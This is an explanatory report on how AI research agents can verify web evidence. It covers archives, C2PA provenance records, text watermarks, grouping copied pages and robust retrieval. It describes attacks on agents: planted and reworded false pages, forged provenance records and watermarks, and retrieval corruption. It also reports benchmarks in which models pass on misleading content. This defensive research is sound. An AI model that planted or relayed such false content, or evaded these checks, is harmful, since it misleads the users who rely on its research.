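In 2025 the organizers added a report for the reader. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), by Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, explains how they scored the reports. Experts researched each article on the open web and listed what an informed reader should know to judge it, weighting each point by importance. The systems didn't have to label an article true or false. Assessors compared the systems' questions and reports with the experts' lists.

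Even the best system's questions covered only about a third of the weighted questions on the experts' lists. Zhang concludes that planning what to look for and putting the results together are now harder than finding documents. *From Questions to Trust Reports* offers some support for this conclusion. It describes a competing system that expanded the search queries and ranked results partly by how trustworthy each site was. It reports that these steps produced more relevant passages from better sites, but that the system's questions and reports still matched the experts' lists only moderately well.

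A model can cover only a third of the list without being wrong about the rest. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how much two experts' lists would overlap, since they would differ somewhat. Newer models may ask better questions. But the result fits what Wineburg and McGrew saw. Someone who studies the College of Pediatricians' footnotes can do a lot of searching without asking why the group split from the Academy.

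The competition was easier than research on the real web in one respect. The systems searched MS MARCO V2.1, a fixed collection of web pages from before ChatGPT, so they never faced pages that somebody had generated to mislead them.

### Keeping the evidence

Investigators who want to use a web page in court must show what it contained when they found it. Mehandru and Koenig point out that journalists developed many of the methods these investigators use, but courts demand more proof of how an item was verified and who has handled it since. The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley produced a written standard for this work, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020). OHCHR published the final edition in 2022.

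The protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Investigators may go through them many times as new information raises new questions.

Before searching, investigators write down the question and separate established facts from assumptions and unknowns. They choose search terms that fit more than one theory of the case, and it may help to note in advance what would count against a suspect or clear one. While searching, they log the terms and search engines that led to each useful item. The protocol does not require them to record every search result because that would be too much work for people, but an agent can do it automatically.

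When investigators collect a page for possible use in court, they save at least its address, its source code and a dated image of the full page. Ideally, they also save any embedded files, the surrounding comments, details of who collected it and how, and a hash value, which is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one comma changes the code, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since collection, but not that the page was true.

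To preserve an item, investigators keep one untouched copy and work on another. They also maintain a chain of custody, a dated record of everyone who has held the item and what they did with it. To verify the item, they then check its source, the technical data in the file and the content itself, including whether it fits other evidence about the place and time.

Agents could adopt most of this with little extra work. If every note included a link to the saved page, the lead agent or a human reviewer could check whether a subagent's summary had left out a caveat. The protocol also advises collecting items that are likely to disappear before verifying them fully. An agent that had saved the bixonimania preprints would still have the jokes that revealed the hoax.

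However, OHCHR warns investigators against collecting more than they need, partly to protect people's privacy. An agent that keeps a full copy of every forum thread it opens could end up storing strangers' medical histories. It could instead keep the search log and hashes for all pages, and full copies of only the pages it relies on.

### What agents often can't do

Human investigators have several tools that many research agents lack. An agent can sometimes find a substitute, but it is usually weaker.

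| Missing tool | Example of a check the agent can't make | Possible substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse image search | Whether a photo of "today's flood" is five years old | Searching for the place name with earlier dates |
| Phone calls | Whether a doctor really gave the quote in an article | The doctor's own papers or public statements |
| Paid records | Whether a full study supports its abstract | A free preprint or an entry in a trial registry |
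| Local knowledge | Whether a photo shows the street the caption names | Local newspapers in the local language |

Closing the first and third gaps takes software and money, and some agents already have these tools. The other two are harder to close. A phone call can produce evidence that isn't on the web, and a local person can notice something no one thought worth writing down. When a conclusion depends on such a check, the agent can tell the user whom to call and what to ask.

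### When the pages about a page are synthetic

Lateral reading works because a publisher controls its own site but not what everyone else says about it. Machine-generated text weakens this check by making it easier to produce favorable pages on other sites. Suppose an agent checks a private clinic by looking for three such pages. Say 70 percent of good clinics have them, and 10 percent of bad clinics also had them when writing them took real effort. Finding the pages would then have a likelihood ratio of 7, enough to raise the probability that the clinic is good from 50 percent to 88 percent. If chatbots make the pages so easy to write that half of bad clinics have them, the ratio falls to 1.4 and the probability rises only to 58 percent.

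This can happen without anyone lying. Business directories may use a chatbot to paraphrase the clinic's own "About us" page, so an agent that leaves the clinic's site ends up reading ten paraphrases of the clinic's description of itself.

The most reliable checks use evidence that the publisher can't change now. This can be a physical feature, such as the ridge near Zelevet, or a record made before anyone had a reason to fake the claim. For example, nobody promoting Alan MacMasters in 2012 could add him to newspapers from 1893. Official records can also help if faking them is a crime or getting them requires an inspection. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov's invented Austin restaurant had no food permit, which a real restaurant would need before it opened. A permit search could therefore distinguish an invented restaurant from a new one, which a search for reviews can't do.

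An agent has to get records such as satellite images from whoever keeps them. A page with the words "satellite images show" is only another page, and the image on it may be false. OHCHR, for example, chose a deepfake satellite image for the cover of the Berkeley Protocol.

Even a genuine record is better at exposing a fake than at proving that something is real. Suppose investigators find that 99 percent of genuine videos match the terrain where they were supposedly filmed, missing the other 1 percent by mistake, and that 20 percent of fakes also match. A match is then about 5 times as likely if the video is genuine as if it is fake, while a mismatch is 80 times as likely if it is fake. If video generators improve at copying real places until 90 percent of fakes match, a match is almost no evidence that a video is genuine (a likelihood ratio of 1.1), but a mismatch is still 10 times as likely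 if the video is fake.

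## What can provenance records prove about a page?

A provenance record is signed or archived data about where a file or page came from and how it has changed since. Investigators compile these records after they find a page. A publisher can also attach one before publishing, so that anyone who receives the file can check who signed it. Engineers developed signed records mainly for photos and video, and they have only recently reached ordinary web text. For now, agents will probably find older records, such as web archives and official registers, more useful.

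### How Content Credentials work

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Suppose the water utility from the lead example publishes its laboratory results as a signed PDF. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the process works roughly as follows.

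1. The utility's software writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. They might give the date, the program that made the file, and whether AI wrote any of the text.
2. The software computes a hash of the file and adds it as another assertion, which ties the record to that exact file.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone who holds the key can produce it.
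4. It adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the owner of the key.
5. An agent that downloads the PDF recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on its trust list.

C2PA maintains a trust list of authorities that issue certificates for hardware and software, so the signer may be a camera or an editing program, and the record may not identify the person who used it. An agent's developer can add other authorities, or individual signers such as the utility.

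If someone later edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new record that refers to the old one. This way, a news photo can have a chain of records going back to the camera.

### What a valid record proves

If every check passes, the agent knows that someone with the key signed the file and that nobody has since changed the parts the hash covers. It doesn't know that the lead results are right, because a utility can sign a false table. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) work for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, but they too write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

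The signature on a provenance record proves only that the signer made the assertions in it. If one assertion is that a person wrote the text, the signature doesn't prove that this is true.

A signature is still useful because it lets an agent apply what it knows about a publisher to a file it found elsewhere. If a stranger posts the utility's signed PDF on a forum, the agent can trust it as much as a copy from the utility's own site. If five sites host a file with the same signed record, the agent can tell that they are one source.

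### How far the standard covers text

PDFs and Word documents could already hold these records, but C2PA didn't support plain text until version 2.3, from December 2025. Version 2.4, from April 2026, has three methods for text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Encypher, which sells related services, says it wrote the text specification.

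| Kind of text | Where the record goes | What breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web page | In the part of the page's code that readers don't see, or in a separate file that the code links to | Any other change to the code, even to its spacing |
| Source code and similar files | In a comment or a block at the top or bottom | Any change to the rest of the file |
| Plain text | In invisible characters, usually after the last visible word | Changing a word, or copying only part of the text |

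The documentation for *c2pa-html 0.2.0*, an independent program that implements the web page method, explains that the hash covers the page's exact bytes. If a publishing system signs a page and a delivery network then tidies the code, the check fails. A news site that puts a different advertisement into the code for each visitor would have to sign every version. So a failed check on a web page is weak evidence of tampering, at least until the agent finds out what changed.

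Many agents would never receive the record because text extraction removes the code that contains it. The developer would have to check the record before extraction and pass the result to the agent with the text.

The plain-text method turns each byte of the record into one of 256 "variation selectors", invisible characters that normally choose between versions of a symbol. They can survive copying and pasting. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a paper for the committee that maintains the Unicode character standard, objects that this breaks the standard's rules for those characters. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, C2PA itself recommends the method only where no other is feasible.

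Filters that protect research agents from hidden instructions look for invisible characters, so they may flag a harmless article because its provenance record is stored in such characters, or strip the record out.

### Forged, altered and expired records

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and several tools that check records. It reports that the tools sometimes accept records they should reject.

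- Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves a photo's location outside the part that the hash covers. The researchers changed the location in one photo, and a checking tool displayed the false one without a warning.
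- They also replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and tools displayed the new date.
- An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

To address the last problem, the specification lets a signer add a timestamp from a trusted service, so tools can later confirm that the certificate was valid when the signer used it. But timestamps are optional, and the researchers' attack shows that tools don't protect them well.

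These demonstrations don't show how often forgery happens. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. An agent can reasonably be less strict when little depends on the answer. But it should still find out whether its tool checks for revoked certificates, and it shouldn't assume that a valid signature protects the location and date.

An accurate record can mislead too. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. For example, someone could use AI to remove a speck of dust from a genuine photo of a protest. The editing program would correctly record the use of AI, and the person could then cite that record as proof that the protest never happened. An agent needs to know which part of the photo changed.

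### Watermarks in text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, so it doesn't depend on metadata. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text was the first one a company built into a working product, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026).

A language model normally picks each next word at random, in proportion to its probabilities. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) outlines how SynthID-Text uses a tournament instead. In a simplified version with one round, the program uses a secret key and the preceding few words to give every possible next word a score of 0 or 1. It then draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks one at random if they tie.

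Suppose the model is completing "The cat slept on the", and its probabilities are 50 percent for "mat", 30 percent for "sofa" and 20 percent for "floor". If only "sofa" has a score of 1, it wins unless both draws miss it:

> P(sofa) = 1 − 0.7² = 0.51

Elsewhere in the text, "sofa" will score 0 and lose, so on average each word appears about as often as it otherwise would.

To detect the watermark, someone with the key works out the score of every word and takes the average. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. For a text of *n* words, the distance from 0.5 in standard deviations is

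> z = (average score − 0.5) / (0.5 / √n)

An average of 0.6 over 400 words gives z = 4, which would happen by chance about three times in 100,000. The same average over 25 words gives z = 1, which would happen about one time in six. The full method uses several rounds to get more information from each word, but it is still less reliable on short passages.

Paraphrasing replaces marked words with words whose scores are random. It also changes the scores of the words that follow, because each word's score depends on the words before it. If only a fifth of the 400 words kept their original scores, the average would fall to about 0.52 and z to 0.8.

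The watermark also barely works on text with only one likely wording. If the model is 99 percent sure that the next word is "Paris", both draws will nearly always be "Paris", so the tournament rarely changes the result. This makes the watermark less useful to research agents, which mostly look for facts.

*SAMark* (2026), which proposes a rival watermark, tested a SynthID detector set to flag 1 percent of unmarked text. The detector caught about 99 percent of unaltered SynthID text, but only between about 25 and 59 percent after most of the attacks tested. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had first found it. That detector also flagged 5.4 percent of unmarked texts, including a standard sentence for typing tests. The two studies used different settings, so the difference between their results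 doesn't mean much, but in both, a simple rewrite defeated the detector much of the time.

An agent also needs access to the right detector, because each company has its own watermark and there is no shared standard. Detectors that don't rely on watermarks, by contrast, can cover text from many companies' models. The publication Indicator reported in August 2026 that it had found detectors for six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of the detectors. People can also add a forged watermark to human writing.

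### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a machine-readable format. It also requires organizations to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’ to help label content* (2026) mentions an exception for content that has had human review or editorial control.

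These duties apply from August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's June 10 press release, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The EU amended the Act in July through the Digital Omnibus, so AI systems already on the market may have a later deadline. The code is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance, according to its summary, *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated* (2026).

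Even with full compliance, many machine-written pages would have no visible label, because a newspaper could use the exception when an editor has reviewed an AI draft. A person who plants false pages can also paraphrase the watermark away and ignore the duty to disclose. Publishers who label their pages will tend to be the ones who follow rules, so an agent that automatically trusted labeled pages less would penalize publishers for being honest.

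### How many records reach the reader?

C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. This counts organizations, so it doesn't show what share of web pages have a record. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2018 study that found copyright metadata, an older kind of metadata, on only 3 percent of images on the internet.

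Many records are also lost before they reach the reader. In a *Washington Post* test that the AI Incident Database describes, reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight social platforms. None of the platforms kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube gave any indication of where the video came from.

Platforms can read a provenance record, discard it and show their own label. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (Indicator, March 2026), Alexios Mantzarlis posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67 percent of what he posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. An Indicator audit in October 2025 found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts.

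Labeling depended on which company's model made the content as well as on the platform. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled everything from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, in which IPTC, a standards body for news organizations, summarizes the March audit. These tests used images and video. Labeling is likely to be less reliable for text, because support for it is newer and the marks are easier to lose.

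### What a missing record means

Suppose 2 percent of honest pages and no fabricated ones have a valid record. An agent then finds a page without one. The likelihood ratio is

> P(no record | honest) / P(no record | fabricated) = 0.98 / 1 = 0.98

If the page had a 50 percent chance of being honest, the missing record lowers that to 49.5 percent, so the agent has learned almost nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as evidence "when present and silent when absent", which is nearly right at this level of adoption.

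The table shows what would happen as more publishers signed their pages.

| Honest pages with a record | Fabricated pages with a record | Likelihood ratio of a missing record | Chance that a page without one is honest (from 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0% | 0.98 | 49.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 0% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 90% | 60% | 0.25 | 20% |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because people who fabricate pages can get certificates too. In that case, a record would also be much weaker evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio of 90/60, or 1.5, unless the agent had reason to trust the signer.

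These shares must count only the records that reach the agent. If 90 percent of honest publishers signed their pages but only one record in ten survived copying and extraction, the agent would find records on 9 percent of honest pages. If no fabricated pages had records, the ratio for a missing record would be 0.91. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that treating missing metadata as suspicious requires applying provenance tools to all content, synthetic or not. Until the tools are applied that widely, a rule against unsigned pages would mostly exclude honest people who lack the software, such as the retired teacher with a blog.

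A missing record can be informative much sooner for a single publisher. Suppose a newspaper signs 95 percent of its articles, and an agent finds an unsigned page with the newspaper's logo on an unfamiliar site. If an impostor can't sign as the newspaper, a genuine page is one-twentieth as likely as a fake to be unsigned, so the chance that this page is genuine falls from 50 percent to about 5 percent. The agent should still look for the article on the newspaper's own site, since a genuine copy may have lost its record.

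### Records an agent can use today

Most pages have no signature, but an agent can often find records about them that somebody else keeps.

A web archive such as the Wayback Machine shows what a page contained on a certain date, and the publisher can't edit the saved copy. Suppose a supplement shop says it posted a warning in March about a contaminated batch. If an archived copy of the page from April lacks the warning, the shop probably added it later. The agent should check that the archive saved all parts of the page at about the same time, since a displayed copy can combine text from one day with images from another. The lack of a saved copy doesn't by itself make a page suspicious, because archives miss much of the web.

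Domain registration dates are easy to look up. If a clinic's website claims it has treated families since 1998 but the domain registration is three weeks old, the agent should look further, though the clinic may just have changed its name. An old date is not very reassuring, because people buy old domains and put new material on them. The date also covers the whole site rather than individual posts, so it would not have helped an agent assess the paid posts that promoted PedoSAT on sites where anyone can post.

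For research papers, an agent can look up the digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that leads to a paper or dataset. The registration record normally gives the title and authors. If a citation's DOI doesn't exist or leads to a different paper, someone may have invented the reference or mistyped the DOI. A DOI is not a sign of quality, since preprint servers issue them for papers nobody has reviewed.

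The agent should also use the DOI to look for a retraction notice. A notice is strong evidence against relying on a paper, as with the *Cureus* article that cited the bixonimania hoax. A missing notice is only weak evidence that a paper is sound. If 2 in 22 faulty papers got a notice, as with the "vegetative electron microscopy" papers, and no sound papers did, a missing notice would have a likelihood ratio of 1/(20/22), or 1.1, in the paper's favor.

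Some software sites already publish signed records that agents can read. The download page for Encypher's library lists the code repository and the exact version that an automated process used to build the files. This helps an agent tell the real library from an imitation, but it doesn't show that the code is safe.

Official registers vary in how much their keepers check. A medical board normally verifies a doctor's qualifications before listing her, while a company register may accept much of what a company files. An agent should find out which kind it is using and make sure that the entry belongs to the right person, since a surgeon in one city may share a name with a licensed surgeon in another.

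The date of an entry can matter as much as its contents. Suppose a paper reports that a drug relieved knee pain, but before enrolling any patients, the researchers had listed walking distance as the main outcome in a clinical trial register. The pain result may be real, but the researchers may also have measured many things and reported the one that improved. The agent should look for the walking result before telling the user that the trial succeeded.

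## What procedure should a research agent follow?

Archives, registers and signatures can each settle one point about a page, but an agent still has to decide what to check first and when to stop. The nine steps below combine methods from investigators, fact-checkers and computer scientists into a new procedure. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

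1. Split the question into separate claims and rank them by how much harm a wrong answer would do.
2. Trace each important claim back to its original source.
3. Group the pages that share an original source.
4. For each group, ask how the source could have known the fact and what it stood to gain from the claim.
5. Leave the page and check the source and the claim elsewhere, preferably in records that the publisher can't change.
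6. Look for evidence that should exist if the claim were true.
7. Combine the groups, counting each one once and allowing for anything they have in common.
8. Before writing, search for evidence against the conclusion and reread the passages it depends on.
9. State the conclusion with a level of confidence, and tell the user if it depends on one source.

### Eight pages about a heat pump

Suppose a homeowner asks whether a Halden 9, a fictional heat pump, could replace her oil boiler. On the coldest nights, at −20 °C, her house needs 6 kilowatts of heat. The agent splits the question into claims about the pump's output in the cold, its price and its warranty. It ranks the output first, because a mistake there could leave her without heat in January. The manufacturer's page is enough for the warranty, since the manufacturer sets the terms.

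The agent finds eight pages saying that the pump delivers at least 6 kilowatts at −20 °C.

- The manufacturer's product page gives 6.04 kilowatts, a result from its own laboratory.
- A press release, a national newspaper, two buying guides and a forum post give the same figure.
- A Finnish testing institute reports, in Finnish, that it measured 6.2 kilowatts.
- A small Finnish newspaper describes the institute's test.

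The national newspaper cites the press release, and one buying guide links to it. The other guide and the forum post name no source, but they are very unlikely to have arrived at 6.04 independently. So six pages come from the manufacturer's test and two from the institute's. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives the rule that two items are independent only if they share no original source. A ninth page that cited both tests would therefore add no independent evidence.

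The agent opens the institute's report instead of relying on the newspaper's description. Anyone can put an institute's name on a text, and according to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models give extra weight to a named source even when nothing confirms that the text came from it.

Suppose one in four pumps of this size can deliver 6 kilowatts at −20 °C, so the starting odds are 1 to 3. The manufacturer is well placed to know the pump's output but has an obvious motive to overstate it. Even if the claim were false, the manufacturer could choose test conditions favorable enough to produce this figure. The agent judges that the manufacturer would publish the figure with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.45 if it were false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.

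The institute sells no heat pumps, and Finland's accreditation register lists it for this kind of test. The agent first estimates a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Then it reads in the report that the manufacturer lent the pump and so could have picked an unusually good one. That raises the chance that a poor model gets a good result from 0.1 to 0.18, and the ratio falls to 5.

If the claim were true, the pump might also appear in a public register of models that have passed an official cold-weather test. The pump has been on sale for only five months, so the agent puts the chance of an entry at 40 percent if the claim is true and 5 percent if it is false. The agent finds no entry, a result with a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of research agents, warns that an item missing from a search snippet may still exist, so the agent has to search the register itself.

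| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reading | | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Manufacturer's test (six pages) | 2 | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Institute's test (two pages) | 5 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| No entry in the register | 0.63 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |

An agent that treated the eight pages as independent would have multiplied the starting odds by 2⁶ × 5² = 1,600 and been 99.8 percent sure.

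Before writing, the agent searches for complaints about the pump in cold weather and for corrections to the institute's report. It finds neither, but this hardly changes the odds, because few owners have had the pump through a winter. Its answer is:

> The Halden 9 can probably heat your house at −20 °C (about a two in three chance), but the only outside test used a pump the manufacturer lent, so I suggest keeping your boiler for the first winter.

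The ratios are rough guesses. If the institute's ratio were half or double the agent's estimate, the final probability would be 51 or 81 percent. The advice would be the same, so the agent doesn't need a more exact figure. Searching the register was still worthwhile because finding the pump there, with a ratio of 8, would have raised the probability to 96 percent, which might have justified removing the boiler. An agent can stop checking when nothing it is likely to find would change its advice.

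### Does grouping pages help?

Current systems often skip the grouping step. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao. All had passed a correctness check, but 33.2 percent cited several web addresses that led back to the same source.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested what happens when a program removes the copies. The researchers simulated a stream of news reports in which each false claim had one original report and ten copies. Four models judged each claim, either from all the reports so far or from one report per group of detected copies.

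| Model | Lies accepted, all reports | Lies accepted, one per group | Truths accepted, all reports | Truths accepted, one per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Removing copies made the models reject more lies without making them doubt everything. They accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer lies, but at most about 4 points fewer truths. They still accepted many lies, because a single false report often convinced them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which improved least, believed 93 percent of lies about invented people after one report.

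A stricter rule, which accepted any claim with two groups behind it and used no model to judge, did badly. It rejected half of the true claims because they had only one source, and it still accepted 57 percent of the lies. The program detected each copy 92 percent of the time, so the chance that it missed at least one of ten was

> 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

and every copy it missed looked like a second source. For this reason, the nine steps don't require a minimum number of sources. An agent should be able to accept a fact from one good source, as long as it tells the user.

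People who plant content can adapt by rewording their copies. The program compared wording and recognized none of the articles that three language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore tried comparing names, dates and figures instead. This method caught 81 to 91 percent of the rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74 percent of the rewrites when the rewriting model also added invented details.

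In another test, the researchers inserted false claims into real news articles and used both methods together. Without grouping, phi4 accepted 57 to 67 percent of the false claims. With grouping, it accepted 9 percent when the copies were exact, 14 percent when a model had rewritten them, and 34 percent when the rewrites contained invented details. So an attacker who knows about the defense can reduce its benefit but not eliminate it.

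Grouping works much less well against two other problems. When journalists wrote their own articles from the same press release or agency story, comparing names and figures recognized only 17 percent of the pairs of articles. And if two outlets agree to tell the same lie but write it separately, there is no copying to detect. An agent has to catch this by considering the outlets' motives and checking records that neither outlet controls.

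### Passing the result to the writing model

Finding the groups helps only if the model writing the report takes them into account. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested this on twelve models. In each of 100 scenarios, a model read five pages that repeated an invented fact from one weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. In 96 matched scenarios, independent records supported the same fact.

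Seven models called the weak claim an established fact in 29 to 96 percent of scenarios. The other five did so in at most 5 percent, and they accepted 79 to 100 percent of the well-supported facts. But two of the five, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, seem to have reacted mainly to how doubtful the original page sounded. When Jiao and colleagues wrote every page in the same neutral style and varied only which pages cited which, Haiku called the claim established in 68 of 100 cases when the pages shared one source and 75 of 100 when they had two independent sources. GPT-5.5 did so in 4 of 100 cases with one shared source and 93 of 100 with two independent sources.

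Models can also judge a claim correctly and then fail to use that judgment later. GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak claims as weak when asked directly, but when it answered from its own written summary of the pages, it described 76 of them as established. Attaching its verdict to the summary reduced this to 3.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the sources and pass its verdict, with a summary, to four cheaper OpenAI models. Those models described none of the 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. Since a lead agent often works from subagents' summaries, this result suggests giving each claim in the notes a label that later steps may not rewrite.

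The perfect scores show that the models followed the label, whether or not it was right. When a weaker model wrongly labeled 41 weak claims as independent, the four writing models presented them as established in 159 of 164 cases. The test was also easier than real research, because the pages showed which page cited which and each label covered a single claim.

The label has to describe the quality of the sources as well as their number. Metales and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64 percent of invented claims after reading one report with no note about its origin. When it read three identical reports with a note that they all came from one agency story, it rejected every claim, including the true ones. It seems to have treated "one source" as "false". A better label for the heat pump would be "two original sources: the manufacturer and an accredited institute that tested a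 borrowed pump".

Developers can also train models to use sources better. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a small model for using independent sources and handling conflicts between them. A different model scored its answers, and the average rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a 7-point scale. The score measures how well an answer uses the available evidence, so a wrong answer could still score well.

### Does checking outside the page help?

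*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that agents need automated fact-checking as a security measure, because filters for hidden instructions don't stop false claims. The paper proposes five steps.

1. Choose the claims that are worth the cost of checking.
2. Search for outside evidence, including existing fact-checks.
3. Investigate the source's reliability and biases.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim, with a rule for cases where evidence is missing or contradictory.
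5. Explain the decision to the user.

The nine-step procedure includes all of these and adds a separate step for grouping copies, which his pipeline lacks.

To test the idea, he wrote 60 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each, a model researching for a user had found a misleading document and had to answer yes or no when asked whether to pass the information on. One document advertised an investment with steady returns of 8 to 12 percent a month, which would compound to at least 150 percent a year.

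Without help, the 19 models passed on between 61.7 and 98.3 percent of the documents. They did worst on charity, where they passed on nearly all the documents. The table shows five models, including those with the lowest and highest rates.

| Model | No help | With a fact-check | With a source warning | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
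| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

With both a fact-check and a source warning, the rates fell to between 0 and 31.7 percent, and 18 of the 19 models passed on no more than 10 percent.

But Schlichtkrull prepared both aids, a fact-check and a source warning, for every scenario and put them in the prompt after the word "However". The experiment therefore shows that models can use good checks, but not that they would make them unprompted or find the right evidence. He notes that the best fact-checking systems at the time judged only 60 to 65 percent of real claims correctly. If an agent could produce both aids for 60 percent of the documents and neither for the rest, GPT-4.1 would pass on about 40 percent (0.6 × 6.7 + 0.4 × 90), assuming its checks never misled it.

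Every document in the test was also misleading, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The source warning worked better than the fact-check for all 19 models, but it is unclear whether they weighed the warning sensibly or rejected anything with a warning attached. Adding true documents from poorly rated sources would show which. *PRA-RAG* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring a defense to keep accuracy above a set level while it reduces successful attacks.

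*DRNOISE* better tests whether agents can do the checking themselves. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent can combine records to work out an answer that no single record states, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered three shipments on time. In one condition, the collection also contained a short, ordinary-looking article that named the wrong supplier.

GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks without the false articles and 12 with them. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the 12 to 28. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67, depending on the version. These instructions closely matched the way the test misled the agent, so they would probably help less on the open web. But the results support giving an agent specific things to check, as the nine steps do, instead of telling it to be careful. Vague warnings also did little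 in Schlichtkrull's test. The warning lines in the official instructions for xAI's Grok 3 included one telling it not to trust sources blindly. Removing those lines raised the share of documents it passed on only from 65 to 70 percent.

The most practical objection to this procedure is that checking takes time and money. Agents already tend to cut effort where it is needed. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task without the false article and 4.5 with it, apparently because the article looked like an answer. An agent that ranks claims by stakes can skip most checks on minor points and use the time and money saved to check the claims that matter.

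Agents can also reuse work. A strong model can assess a claim's sources once, and cheaper models can rely on its label. Background checks on publishers are also easy to store. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) provides a public collection of documents on 200 media sources so that researchers can test background checks without paying for new searches. A collection like this needs regular updates because a site can change owners.

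### Answering from each page separately

Another approach limits how much influence any one page can have. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system called RobustRAG, in which a model answers the question from each passage separately, so a false passage can't affect how it reads the others. A program then combines the answers.

Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, and one of ten passages falsely says Mount Fuji. The program extracts the key words from each of the ten answers and counts how many answers contain each word. "Everest" might appear in nine answers and "Fuji" in one. With the researchers' usual settings, a word must appear in at least two answers when all ten passages produce an answer, so the program discards "Fuji". The model writes its final answer from the remaining words without seeing the passages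 again.

For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a simple vote. If the genuine passages put one answer ahead by more votes than the attacker controls, the attacker can't change the result, whatever the false passages say. With one false passage in ten, the program was guaranteed to answer about 70 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 26 to 38 percent of questions with short written answers. It did better against actual attacks, cutting their success rates from as high as 100 percent to 15 percent or less.

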